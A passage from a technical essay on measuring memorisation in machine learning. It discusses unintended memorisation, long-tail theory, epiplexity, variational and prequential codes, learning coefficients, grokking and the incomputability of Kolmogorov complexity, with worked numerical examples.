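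Unintended memorisation is measured relative to a reference model, so it doesn't depend on the number of rows in this way. If the reference model includes the parity rule, the trained model adds no information about the labels, and unintended memorisation is zero from the start. If the reference model models the labels as coin tosses, the estimate is 50 bits after 50 rows and 1,000 after 1,000, even though the trained model is the same throughout.

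### Facts seen once

A training set might mention only once that a certain village was founded in 1387. If there are 1,024 possible years and 1,024 villages, stating the year takes 10 bits and naming the village takes another 10. Adding the fact as an exception therefore makes the model 20 bits longer but the encoded data only 10 bits shorter, which is excess complexity. The exception would shorten the total description only if the fact appeared at least three times. A year that appears once also counts as noise under the structure function.

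How much of a stored fact counts as unintended memorisation depends on whether the reference model already contains that fact. If a model stores the year a village was founded, the year counts as 0 bits when the reference describes the full source, including that year, but as 10 bits when the reference is a language model whose training data never mentioned the village.

Feldman argues that a learner may have to store rare examples to predict well. He treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as species of bird photographed from different angles. Their frequencies have a long tail, meaning that many subpopulations are rare but together make up a substantial share of the data. A dataset of n examples will therefore contain many singletons, each the only example from its subpopulation. Some singletons come from subpopulations with a frequency of about 1/n, which are likely to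 appear again, while others come from subpopulations so rare that storing them is almost useless. The learner cannot tell the two kinds apart from a single example, so it has to store both to keep the useful ones.

Feldman measures label memorisation counterfactually, by how much leaving an example out of training lowers the chance of predicting its label correctly. If the rest of the data do not help to predict a singleton's label, a learner can fit it only by memorising it. In the simplest version of the model, where every subpopulation is a single point, he proves that

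error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong).

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once. If a frequency α comes from a known prior, then

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

The factor α(1 − α)^(n−1) is proportional to the chance that an item with frequency α appears exactly once in n samples, so it gives more weight to the frequencies most likely to produce singletons.

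Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and each one that the model fails to fit adds about 0.47/50,000 to the error. Getting all of them wrong would add 8 percentage points. With ten equally common classes, guesses are right a tenth of the time, so the increase is about 7 points. The lowest achievable error in this case is about 15%.

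The same argument can apply to a wrong label. If the learner has only one example of a subpopulation and its label is more likely right than wrong, the best policy is to store that label, even though it will sometimes be wrong. In a well-represented subpopulation, the learner can use the other examples to correct a wrong label.

Feldman cites differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the model, as evidence from real networks. It reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographed house numbers, but only from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits, which presumably have a shorter tail. Private training also adds random noise, so the loss of memorised examples may not explain the whole difference. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorisation also helps because a model can combine memorised rare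 examples with other features to handle new cases.

### Storing irrelevant details

A label takes only a few bits. Brown and colleagues prove that accurate learning can also require a model to store most of the content of its singletons, including details with no bearing on the task. For n examples of d bits each, they construct tasks in which every learner with nearly the lowest possible error satisfies

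I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd).

The model M therefore holds information about the dataset X in proportion to the dataset's full size, even for an observer who already knows the source P.

In one of these tasks, each subpopulation has its own random reference string. Each example is a prefix of that string, of random length and with some bits flipped, and the learner must predict the next bit. Suppose there are 1,000 subpopulations, 1,000 examples and reference strings of 10,000 bits, and each bit flips with probability 1/10. About 368 examples will be the only one from their subpopulation, with an average length of 5,000 bits. Each bit carries 0.469 bits of noise, so these examples contain about 863,000 bits of noise in total. The theorem subtracts about 10,000 bits for the names of the subpopulations, so a learner with the lowest possible error must store at least 850,000 bits about the noise. It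 cannot leave out the flipped bits because it cannot identify them from a single copy of a string.

In another task, each subpopulation fixes the values of a few features and leaves the others random, and the learner must identify which subpopulation an example comes from. A learner given the source would need a model of only about n log(n/ε) log d bits to come within ε of the lowest possible error. A learner with only one example of a subpopulation cannot distinguish its defining features from the random ones, so it needs a number of bits proportional to nd. Brown and colleagues trained simple classifiers on such synthetic data and attacked them using only their outputs. On average, the attacks recovered over 97% of the bits in examples that were the only ones from their subpopulation.

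The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, which is a considerable simplification for language or images. A learner also needs to store less as the dataset grows, because singletons become rarer and several examples together reveal which details are irrelevant. Similarly, *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) finds that, for high-dimensional binary data, memorisation is necessary when only one relevant example is available.

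These 850,000 bits are unintended memorisation, since they remain unknown to someone who knows the source. Whether they are also excess complexity depends on how the model stores them. Suppose the learner scores its model on every bit of the strings, as a language model does, and keeps a probability for each bit of each reference string. When it sees one noisy bit, it moves the corresponding probability from 0.5 to 0.9. This adds 0.53 bits of inference information and 0.53 bits of prediction information, so the two gains are equal for the singletons. Duersch and Catanach prove that the posterior is also the optimal belief for its description, so none of it is excess for that description.

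The other subpopulations justify having reference strings at all. About 264 of them have two or more examples, and a second example saves about 0.32 bits at each position it shares with the first. Once those savings offset the bits needed to specify the general form of the model, applying it to the singletons takes no extra bits.

The result changes if the model's description must include the observed strings. Each bit of a singleton then takes one bit to store and saves only 0.85 bits, because the reference bit may have been different. The shortest code would leave the singletons out, and the model would lose the accuracy they provide. The code length for the training data does not account for a detail's usefulness in future cases, so penalising stored detail can make predictions worse when each detail has appeared only once but may be needed again.

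### Pseudorandom data

A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short random seed into a long string. If the generator is secure, no efficient test can reliably tell the string from coin tosses. Suppose the seed has 128 bits, the generator takes 2,000 bits to describe, and the output is a million binary labels. The Kolmogorov complexity of the labels is then at most about 2,128 bits, while a lookup table needs a million bits.

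Under the structure function, pseudorandom labels contain almost no noise, because a short model that states the generator and the seed determines every label. If the learner could have chosen that model, the lookup table has a great deal of excess complexity. But a real learner has no practical way to find the seed. If its feasible set excludes the short model, the table is again compared with a model that treats the labels as coin flips, as it was for truly random labels.

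The definition of unintended memorisation and its usual estimate give different results for pseudorandom labels. If the reference model knows the generator but not the seed, the shortest program for the labels needs only the seed, so by the definition the table can contain at most about 128 bits of unintended memorisation. The estimate uses the reference model's probabilities instead. An efficient reference model cannot do noticeably better than assigning each label a probability of one half, so the estimate is a million bits. Software normally uses this kind of generator to produce "random" training data too, so measurements of a model's capacity on such data make sense only if one ignores the short program that produced them.

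Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, respond by limiting the observer's computing time. They consider programs P that can calculate the probability of any string of n bits, and draw samples from the same distribution, within T(n) steps. For random data X, let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E log(1/P(X)),

where |P| is the length of the program and E is the average over X. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with it:

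S_T(X) = |P*|, H_T(X) = E log(1/P*(X)).

Epiplexity is thus the structure that an observer with limited time can use, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks like noise.

For n bits from a secure generator G with a random seed of k bits, Finzi and colleagues prove that

n − 2 − nε(k) < H_Poly(G) ≤ n + c and S_Poly(G) ≤ c + nε(k).

The subscript refers to observers that run in time polynomial in n, c is a constant, and ε(k) is the small advantage that an efficient test can have in telling the output from coin tosses. The proof uses a good model as a test. Probabilities sum to one, so no model can give a probability of 2^(−(n−t)) or more to more than 2^(n−t) strings. A truly random string is one of these with probability at most 2^(−t). If the generator's outputs were among them much more often, the model could be used to tell those outputs from random strings.

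The output is therefore almost entirely noise to such an observer. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed and would find only k bits of randomness. Secure generators have not been proved to exist, though modern cryptography relies on them. The theorem also depends on averaging over seeds, because any particular output can be produced by a short, fast program that contains the generator and the right seed. A time limit on Kolmogorov complexity is thus not enough to make pseudorandom strings count as noise.

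Requiring the model to calculate probabilities quickly also removes the earlier difficulty with million-bit rules. The set of everything that million-bit programs can produce is short to describe, but calculating probabilities from it would require running an astronomical number of programs.

Finzi and colleagues tested their two measures, epiplexity and time-bounded entropy, on cellular automata, which are rows of binary cells that repeatedly update according to each cell's own value and those of its two neighbours. For each rule, they trained language models on 100 million tokens to predict the state of a 64-cell row 48 updates after a random start. They estimated epiplexity from the course of training, since nobody can search all the programs. Rule 15 produces a simple, periodic pattern, and both measures were low. Rule 30 produced the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity,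 because the models made no progress. Rule 54 produced some of each, and the models' loss kept falling slowly during training.

All three update rules are equally short, so a learner with enough computing power could apply any of them 48 times. Under rule 54, a learner without that power can still improve its predictions by learning which patterns form and how they collide. In another experiment, epiplexity rose with computing power and then dropped abruptly once a model could carry out the updates one at a time. A long model of data generated by a short rule may therefore contain much usable structure. Its extra length counts as memorisation only if the learner could have used the short rule.

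Images can also be mostly noise in this sense. For CIFAR-5M, a set of small computer-generated images, Finzi and colleagues estimate that over 99% of the information was random to models with up to 160 million parameters. Much of this random information was the exact pixel values.

### Where the definitions agree

Only the random labels count as memorised under every definition.

| What the model contains | Excess complexity | Unintended memorisation | Noise in the model |
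|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random labels | Yes, sometimes by a small margin | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| A true fact seen once | Yes if written as an exception; a parameter can break even | None if the reference has the fact; otherwise 10 bits | 10 bits |
| The parity rule after 50 rows | Yes, but not from row 93 | None if the reference has the rule; otherwise 50 bits | Yes, but not from row 93 |
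| A table of a million pseudorandom labels | Yes if the learner could have used the seed | At most about 128 bits by definition; a million by the usual estimate | Almost none with unlimited time; nearly all with limited time |

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026), a philosophical account, treats memorisation as the limiting case in which a model's description length grows with the dataset instead of reflecting the complexity of the regularities. A table of random labels grows by one bit per row. The parity rule takes 112 bits whether there are 50 rows or a million, so it does not count as memorisation even while the evidence for it is weak. With noisy labels, a model that lists the exceptions grows by about 0.47 bits per row, while one that stores only the number of exceptions hardly grows.

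Rare facts are harder to classify. If a model stores the founding year of every village it encounters, its description length will grow for as long as new villages keep appearing, as a memorising model's would. But Freeborn also describes memorised information as specific to one sample, so it would not help with another dataset from the same source. A founding year would still be correct in the other dataset, while a list of randomly flipped labels would be useless. The growth test also requires training on datasets of several sizes, because a single finished model has only one description length.

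## Measuring the description length of a trained network

Even that one description length is hard to find for a neural network. The obvious measure is the size of the stored file, which is the number of parameters times the bits used for each. Blier and Ollivier (2018) point out in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that a network with a million 32-bit parameters would then take 32 million bits. The labels of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes, take only 50,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 166,000 bits without any model, so by this count no network of that size could shorten their description.

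A network's file size overstates its complexity for two reasons. The file is just as large before training, when it contains only random starting values that a random number generator can reproduce from a seed of a few bits. After training, most weights can also change slightly without affecting the predictions, so many of their digits carry no information about the data.

A trained network can still have a long description after ordinary compression. Blier and Ollivier cite a compressed CIFAR-10 network that takes 14 million bits. Another method restricts the network's weights to a random subspace, and training sets the 2,900 numbers that specify their position in it. At 32 bits each, these numbers take 92,800 bits, but the network classifies only 70% of test images correctly.

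### Noisy weights and the bits-back argument

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) proposed learning during training how precisely to specify each weight. The simplest code rounds all weights to the same precision and gives them a Gaussian prior, which amounts to weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights. Hinton and van Camp call the uniform precision "a terrible waste of bits", because a network may need only very rough values for some weights.

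Their method was an early form of variational training, with a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. The sender transmits these noisy weights using the bits-back scheme described earlier for the leaf of a decision tree. Stating a value w to within a small tolerance t takes log(1/(t P(w))) bits under the prior P, and the receiver later recovers log(1/(t Q(w))) bits, where Q is the posterior. The tolerance cancels, so the net message length is log(Q(w)/P(w)) bits. Its average under Q is D(Q‖P), the weight's inference information. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces the scheme to work by Wallace in 1990.

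Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training gives a weight a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.001, sending the weight takes 11.48 bits on average and the receiver recovers 8.69, so the net description length is 2.79 bits. A tolerance ten times finer adds 3.32 bits to both figures and leaves the net length unchanged. If the network could tolerate a standard deviation of 0.5, the net length would be only 0.64 bits, and it would be zero if the weight's posterior equalled its prior.

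Noise also makes the predictions worse, which lengthens the code for the labels. The variational code adds the two costs:

L_var = D(Q‖P) + E_Q log(1/p(y | x, θ)).

Minimising this is the same as maximising the evidence lower bound. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) uses the first term to measure the complexity of probes, which are small classifiers trained on the internal states of a larger network.

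Blier and Ollivier used the variational code on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With the true labels, the code was shorter than the uniform code, and about half of it described the weights. With random labels, it settled at the uniform length and the weights held no information, because storing the labels in them would have saved no bits overall. Ordinary training did make the same kind of network fit the random labels, so its weights must have stored information about them. This conflicts with Blier and Ollivier's reading of the variational result as evidence that networks which fit random labels have learned nothing.

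### The learning coefficient

The variational code treats each weight separately, but a change in one weight can often cancel a change in another. A code can use this by considering the whole region of weight space that gives nearly the same predictions. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) develop such a code in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, using singular learning theory, which studies models where many parameter settings give the same predictions.

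Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose predictions are within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε from the target, and let V₀ be the volume of all allowed settings. Specifying a setting in the acceptable region takes log(V₀/V(ε)) bits. A theorem from singular learning theory states that, for small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1),

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. Apart from the slowly changing logarithmic factor, halving the permitted error adds λ bits to the description.

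As an example, suppose a single weight w lies between −1 and 1 and the permitted error is 0.0001. If the error is w², then w must be within 0.01 of zero, which is 1% of the range, so specifying it takes 6.64 bits and λ is 1/2. If the error is w⁴, then w can be anywhere within 0.1 of zero, which is 10% of the range, so specifying it takes 3.32 bits and λ is 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the error takes no bits.

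Urdshals and colleagues prove that some two-part code for n examples exceeds the ideal code, which knows the true source, by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1) bits.

The permitted error in this code shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because n examples cannot justify a finer distinction. In a classical model with d parameters, λ is d/2 if the data can determine all of them, and smaller if some are redundant. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that the network can represent their true source exactly. Neither assumption holds for a language model trained on ordinary text.

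They therefore tested the connection on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they estimated the local learning coefficient, which describes the region around its trained weights, and measured how far they could compress the weights before the loss rose by a set amount. Models with larger estimated coefficients were less compressible. When they compressed the weights by rounding them, the relationship was linear over much of training. Nobody knows the true coefficients of models this large, so the results show only that two imperfect measures of complexity are correlated.

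The same ratio of bits to error can rank parts of a network from memorising to general. Suppose the network adds two numbers modulo 113, so there are 113² = 12,769 possible questions. One part, or circuit, stores the answer to a single question, which takes about 6.8 bits. Another computes the answer to every question and takes 5,000 bits. If each circuit raises the odds of a correct answer by the same factor wherever it applies, the general circuit has 12,769 times the effect on the average log-odds. A circuit's learning coefficient is its number of bits divided by its effect, and it is about 17 times as large for the circuit that stores one answer as for the general circuit.

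As the permitted error increases, the shortest description of the network drops the stored answers first. But training may produce stored answers before the general circuit, because each one is over 700 times smaller than that circuit and may be easier to find. This could explain why some networks memorise before they generalise. The analysis assumes that circuits contribute independently, and large networks may not divide into such circuits.

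### Weight compression during grokking

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) tracks the description length of small transformers as they move from memorising to generalising. The networks learned arithmetic modulo 113 from 20% or 30% of the possible questions. They quickly learned to answer these questions, but answered the rest correctly only after much more training, and only if the training included regularisation, which discourages complex weights.

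The size of the raw weights after compression with bzip2, a standard file compressor, barely changed during training. Random digits left over from the starting values and the training process took up most of the compressed file. DeMoss and colleagues therefore removed detail that made little difference to the loss. They replaced weight matrices with approximations that need fewer numbers, rounded those numbers, and searched for the most compressible result that changed the loss by less than a fixed tolerance. The compressed files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simpler methods.

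With this procedure, the description length rose while the regularised networks memorised and fell as they generalised. This pattern appeared at several tolerances. Unregularised networks stayed complex and never generalised. Rounding alone gave estimates about twice as large and did not show this pattern in some networks trained with weight decay. DeMoss and colleagues argue that the size of the weights is not an adequate substitute for description length, because small weights can still hold fine detail.

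The size of a compressed file gives only an upper bound on complexity, so a high value may mean that the compressor missed a regularity. The paper's regularisation method also encourages simple matrices and coarse weights. The compressor exploits these same features, so networks trained with the method are easier to compress.

The absolute values were too large to guarantee good predictions. DeMoss and colleagues used the bound

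expected error ≤ training error + √[(K + 2 log K + log(1/δ))/(2n)],

where K is the network's description length, n is the number of training examples and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. With 2,554 training questions, the square root exceeds 1 once K passes about 5,100 bits, and the bound then says nothing about an error rate. Merely listing the 2,554 answers would take about 17,400 bits. None of the networks was simple enough for a useful guarantee. The method is thus better at showing changes in complexity than at deciding whether a network is simpler than a table of its data.

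### The prequential code

The prequential code avoids describing the weights. The sender and the receiver both have the inputs and agree on an architecture, starting weights, a training procedure and a random seed. Only the sender has the labels. They then proceed as follows:

1. The sender encodes the first label using the untrained model's probabilities.
2. The receiver decodes it, and both train identical copies of the model on that example.
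3. The sender encodes the next label using the updated model, and both train again.
4. After the last label, both have the same data and the same trained model.

If p_i is the model trained on the first i examples, the total is

L_preq = Σ log(1/p_(i−1)(y_i | x_i)).

For the leaf with nine A's and one B, suppose the learner starts with a flat prior and the B comes last. The learner gives the A's probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 9/10. These multiply to 1/10, so the nine A's take log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. The B has probability 1/11 and takes another 3.46 bits. The total is 6.78 bits, the same as with the evidence code, because the probabilities of successive labels under exact Bayesian updating always multiply to the evidence.

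Retraining a neural network after every label would take too long, so in practice the sender encodes labels in blocks. If the leaf's labels come in two blocks of five, the first takes 5 bits under the uniform code. The learner then gives A a probability of 6/7, and the second block takes 3.70 bits. The total rises to 8.70 bits, although the data and the final model are the same.

Blier and Ollivier compared several codes for the CIFAR-10 labels. The lengths for 32-bit weights, the compressed network and the random subspace cover only the weights, so the full codes would be longer.

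| Code | Thousands of bits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no model | 166 | 10% |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Compressed network | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Random subspace | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 45.3 | 93.3% |

On MNIST, the prequential code took 4,100 bits and the variational code 22,200, against 199,000 for the uniform code. The variational code did much worse even though its training directly minimises code length. It also favoured small networks with poor test accuracy.

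Part of the excess may be the divergence between Q and the true posterior. Blier and Ollivier suggest that the optimisation may have been imperfect, or that independent Gaussian weights may approximate the posterior poorly. Changing the prior made little difference. They also think the exact Bayesian code may itself be longer than the prequential one. In simple models with enough data, two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes have nearly the same length, but the theorem that shows this requires assumptions that deep networks violate.

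Early in the prequential code, a large network has few examples to learn from and may predict worse than chance. The best CIFAR-10 network began to encode new labels in fewer bits than the uniform code after 1,000 examples, but needed 5,000 to make up for the extra bits it had used early on. Switching between models as the data grow reduces the number of extra bits.

### Prequential regret

The 45,300 bits encode the labels and also let the receiver reconstruct the network. To estimate how much of this total belongs to the network, Blier and Ollivier suggest subtracting the number of bits that the final model needs for the same labels:

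R = L_preq − L_final.

This is the prequential regret. For the leaf, the final model gives A a probability of 5/6, so the ten labels take 4.95 bits and the regret is 1.83 bits. If the sender instead divides the labels into two blocks of five, the regret is 3.74 bits. The regret depends on this division, so comparisons between networks need to use the same one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the model's description length as the area between the curve of the loss on each new example and the final loss.

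The regret is a difference between two codes for labels, so it is not obvious that it measures the weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* connects the two with a theorem. Let X be the inputs, Y the labels and θ the trained weights. Let T(θ | X) be the probability that training produces θ when the inputs are fixed and the source generates the labels. The theorem assumes

p_θ(Y | X) ≥ T(Y | X, θ).

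The left-hand side is the probability that the trained network gives to all its training labels together. The right-hand side is the probability that these were the training labels, as judged by someone who sees the inputs and the finished weights. Under this condition,

E R ≥ H(θ | X) − H(θ | X, Y) + E D(P‖p_preq),

where P is the true distribution of the labels and p_preq is the distribution that the prequential code uses.

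The first two terms on the right together equal the mutual information between the labels and the weights, given the inputs. If training involves no randomness, the labels and inputs determine the weights, so H(θ | X, Y) is zero. The mutual information then equals H(θ | X), the average length of an ideal code for the trained weights. This code is based on how often the training procedure produces each set of weights, so it can be much shorter than any code someone could write down in practice.

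To prove the theorem, write the regret as log(p_θ(Y | X)/p_preq(Y | X)). Replacing the numerator with T(Y | X, θ) cannot increase it, because of the assumed condition. By Bayes' theorem,

T(Y | X, θ) = P(Y | X) T(θ | X, Y)/T(θ | X).

Substituting this and averaging gives the result.

The condition can fail when a network underfits, because it gives its training labels a low probability, which makes the left-hand side small. It can also fail under strong memorisation, because the weights identify the labels almost uniquely, which pushes the right-hand side close to one. Suppose a network has stored 1,000 coin tosses and gives each correct label a probability of 0.99. The joint probability is 0.99^1000, or about 2^(−14.5), but the weights determine the labels with certainty. If each label took one bit when first encoded, the regret is 985.5 bits, less than the 1,000 bits that the weights hold.

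The shortfall in this example equals the final code length, 14.5 bits. On average it can never exceed the final code length, because T(Y | X, θ) is at most one. Memorisation with almost no training loss therefore weakens the bound only slightly, but underfitting can weaken it a lot. Nobody can check the condition directly for a real network, because that would require knowing how often training produces each possible set of weights.

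*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* also derives a bound on test errors from the regret, but the bound is vacuous. The derivation splits m + n examples at random into m for training and n for testing, and its code must specify the split. If there are N possible splits, the bound can exclude only outcomes with probability below 1/N. But each split has probability exactly 1/N, including one that puts as many errors as possible in the test set. The bound therefore allows every test prediction to be wrong, however small the regret. The version for randomised training has the same problem.

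The experiments provide better evidence. They covered 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10 that varied in depth, batch size, weight decay, random seed and subset of the data. Each run used up to 40 blocks of increasing size. Among networks with training accuracy above 85%, the regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training and test data. This held whether the gap was measured in loss or classification error.

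An estimate of the mutual information between the training data and the weights had correlations of only 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in error. The paper attributes this poor result to one step of the estimate, which fits a Gaussian distribution to a huge number of weights. Mutual information may still be a good measure of memorisation, since the theorem uses a closely related quantity. A measure that combined information in the weights with information in the network's internal representations did better, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.72.

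On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlations across 99 networks were also above 0.9. Three of the networks had negative regret, which cannot be an upper bound on a description length. These three had heavy weight decay and training accuracy below 25%, so they clearly underfit.

### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final model's loss on new data instead of its loss on the training data. If L_test is the average number of bits per test label, the excess description length is

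EDL = L_preq − n L_test.

It measures how much the network learned about the source, while the regret also includes what it learned only about the sample. Subtracting one definition from the other gives

R = EDL + (n L_test − L_final).

The term in brackets is n times the generalisation gap in loss. The regret per example therefore contains the gap that it predicted in the CIFAR experiments, so some of the correlation follows from arithmetic. The prequential code also tests each model on examples it has not yet seen, which makes L_preq similar to a series of test losses. The high correlation is therefore weaker evidence for a link between complexity and generalisation than it first appears, although the regret is still useful because it needs no separate test set.

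Three earlier examples show how the two measures differ. In the first, a network stores random labels and predicts 1/2 for any new input. In the second, a learner starts with the parity rule and the coin hypothesis, weighted by their lengths of 112 and 20 bits. In the third, a learner learns the founding years of 1,024 villages from 1,024 questions, each about a village drawn at random, and each unknown year takes 10 bits.

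| What the model learns | Regret | EDL | n × gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random labels | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| The parity rule, from 1,000 rows | 92 | 92 | 0 |
| Founding years, from 1,024 questions | 6,470 | 2,700 | 3,770 |

The 1,024 questions cover about 647 villages, and the regret counts every year the model has stored. Excess description length is lower because 37% of test questions concern villages the model has not seen. The gap in loss does not measure useless memorisation, because every stored year is correct and could help with a later question.

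Donoway and colleagues give a general formula for this case. With K equally common facts, each saving Δ bits once learned,

EDL ≈ KΔ[1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)].

The amount per example rises until n is about 1.79 K, then falls as repeated facts become more common. Learning a rule for a rare kind of input adds little, because a rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of inputs reduces the average test loss by only πΔ.

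Excess description length (EDL) is non-negative on average if no training step increases the expected loss on new data. Overconfident memorisation violates this condition. If the network trained on random labels assigned probability 0.99 to an arbitrary guess for each new input, its test loss would be 3.33 bits per label and its EDL about −2,330 bits. The EDL of zero in the table requires the network to assign equal probability to both labels on new inputs.

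A binary label can provide more than one bit of information, but only if the label is surprising. Suppose eight rules are equally likely, and only one of them predicts a 1 for a certain input. Seeing a 1 provides 3 bits and identifies the rule. A 0 is seven times as likely and provides only 0.19 bits, so the average is 0.54 bits. The average information from a label cannot exceed the label's own entropy, although Donoway and colleagues suggest that it can.

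They mainly study fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a particular task. Fine-tuning may add a new ability or only bring out one the model already has. They report that adapters start to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable parameter when the model already has the ability, and above about 1 bit when the ability is new. Neither EDL nor the regret includes information the model stored before fine-tuning. A model that had already stored all the training labels could encode them in almost no bits, and both measures would be close to zero.

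### In-context learning as prequential coding

A complete prequential code must therefore include a description of the learner itself. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, write this as

K(D) ≤ L_preq(D; T) + K(T),

up to a constant, where D is the dataset and T is the learner. They apply this to in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. The network's fixed weights define the learner, and its internal activations hold the model it has learned from the prompt so far.

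A language model's training loss, summed over a sequence, is exactly the prequential code length. That length is the final model's code length plus the regret, so training on many sequences favours learners whose in-context models are both accurate and simple. Using many datasets also keeps the learner from storing just one of them. But the training loss doesn't include the learner's complexity, K(T), so nothing directly limits it.

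To test the effect of the prequential objective, Elmoznino and colleagues trained two sets of networks with the same architecture. One set learned to predict answers to new questions, and the other to predict answers already in the prompt. Each network had to summarise the prompt in a short list of numbers, which prevented it from looking up an answer. The networks trained on new questions predicted better when the prompt contained few examples, but the difference disappeared with long prompts. Given 15 noisy points from a cubic curve, the networks trained on new questions inferred smooth curves, while the others fitted the noise with high-degree polynomials.

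They also compared in-context learning with ordinary gradient descent, which trained a new network on each dataset. In-context learning did better with little data. On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, gradient descent did better once there were many examples, because the in-context learner underfitted.

GPT-4, a leading language model of 2023, did worse on the Mastermind task than a baseline that only counted how often each label had appeared in the prompt. A much smaller network trained on Mastermind games did far better than both. A learner that gives short codes for the kinds of data it was trained on may give long codes for data from a new task, even when those data follow a simple rule.

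## Why the Solomonoff prior cannot be computed, and what replaces it

The Solomonoff prior would avoid this weakness, because it gives some weight to every program and so to any rule that a new task might follow. But no program can compute either the prior or Kolmogorov complexity exactly. Practical measurements have to use substitutes, and each substitute changes which regularities count.

### A search for complex strings

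No program can compute K(x) for every string x. Suppose one could. A second program could then go through all strings in order of length, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. Such a string exists because programs of a million bits or fewer can print only finitely many strings. The second program consists of the first program, a short search routine and the number one million. The number takes about 30 bits, so if the first program and the routine take 10,000, the second program is about 10,030 bits long. But it prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

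The argument holds however long the first program is. Stating a limit of τ takes only about log τ + 2 log log τ bits, so there is always a limit that exceeds the length in bits of the whole search program.

Duersch and Catanach consider a test for whether a given program ever produces a given output. With this test, one could find K(x) by trying programs in order of length. Since K(x) is uncomputable, no such test can exist. This connects the result to the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve for all programs.

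The prior's predictions are also incomputable. For any computable predictor, there is a sequence whose next bit is always the one to which the predictor assigns lower probability. This sequence is computable, because a program can run the predictor and output the less probable bit, and the predictor is wrong at every step. The Solomonoff prior makes only a limited number of such errors on any computable sequence, so it cannot be a computable predictor. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Tom Sterkenburg's stronger conclusion that no computable approximation can have any of the prior's optimality properties.

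### Approximation from one side

One can still approximate K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel, starting new ones while the earlier ones continue. Whenever a program prints x and halts, its length is an upper bound on K(x). The shortest length found so far eventually reaches K(x), but nobody can tell when, because a shorter program that prints x may still be running.

There is no comparable procedure for lower bounds. A program could search all the proofs in a formal system for one showing that some string has a complexity above a million bits, and then print that string. If the system proves only true statements and the program is shorter than a million bits, no such proof can exist, because the program would itself be a shorter description of the string. This is a form of Chaitin's incompleteness theorem. It means nobody can prove that a particular table, if large enough,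 has no short rule behind it. Experiments with random strings rely on probability instead, since almost no random strings have short programs.

The approximation of the prior probability P(x) has the opposite bias, rising from below as each newly found program adds to the sum. A prediction is a ratio of two such sums, so it can move either way. In the earlier example with one 10-bit program and three 11-bit programs, the predicted probability of a 1 is 1 when the search has found only the 10-bit program. As the search finds the others, the probability falls to 2/3, then 1/2, then 2/5, and programs found later could raise it again.

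### Halting, search and sampling

Three separate obstacles stand between a real learner and the exact prior, and they distort measurements of memorisation in different ways.

Because of the halting problem, a researcher has to cut off programs that might still have produced the data. Shaw and colleagues use a bounded form of Kolmogorov complexity, which counts only programs that finish within fixed limits on steps and memory. It is computable and falls towards K(x) as the limits rise, but any fixed limit excludes rules that take too long to run. Suppose 1,000 binary labels follow a 200-bit rule that needs a trillion steps, and the limit is a billion. If no short rule runs within the limit, the labels will look like 1,000 bits of noise, and a model that predicts them will appear to have memorised them.

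The search would be too large even if every program halted. There are about 5 × 10^33 strings of 112 bits, the length of the parity rule. Checking them all at a billion billion per second would take about 165 million years.

Failing to find a short program can lead a researcher to overestimate or underestimate memorisation. If a network computes parity but the researcher can describe its weights only in a million bits, the parity rule looks like stored data. If the network is instead a lookup table of parity values, a researcher who misses the rule lacks the simpler program that would have shown the table to be needlessly complex.

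Even a researcher who has found some good programs has a sampling problem, because those programs may not represent the full posterior average. In the earlier example, a learner who finds only the 10-bit program uses 1.32 more bits than the full mixture would, and the excess comes from the incomplete sample rather than the data.

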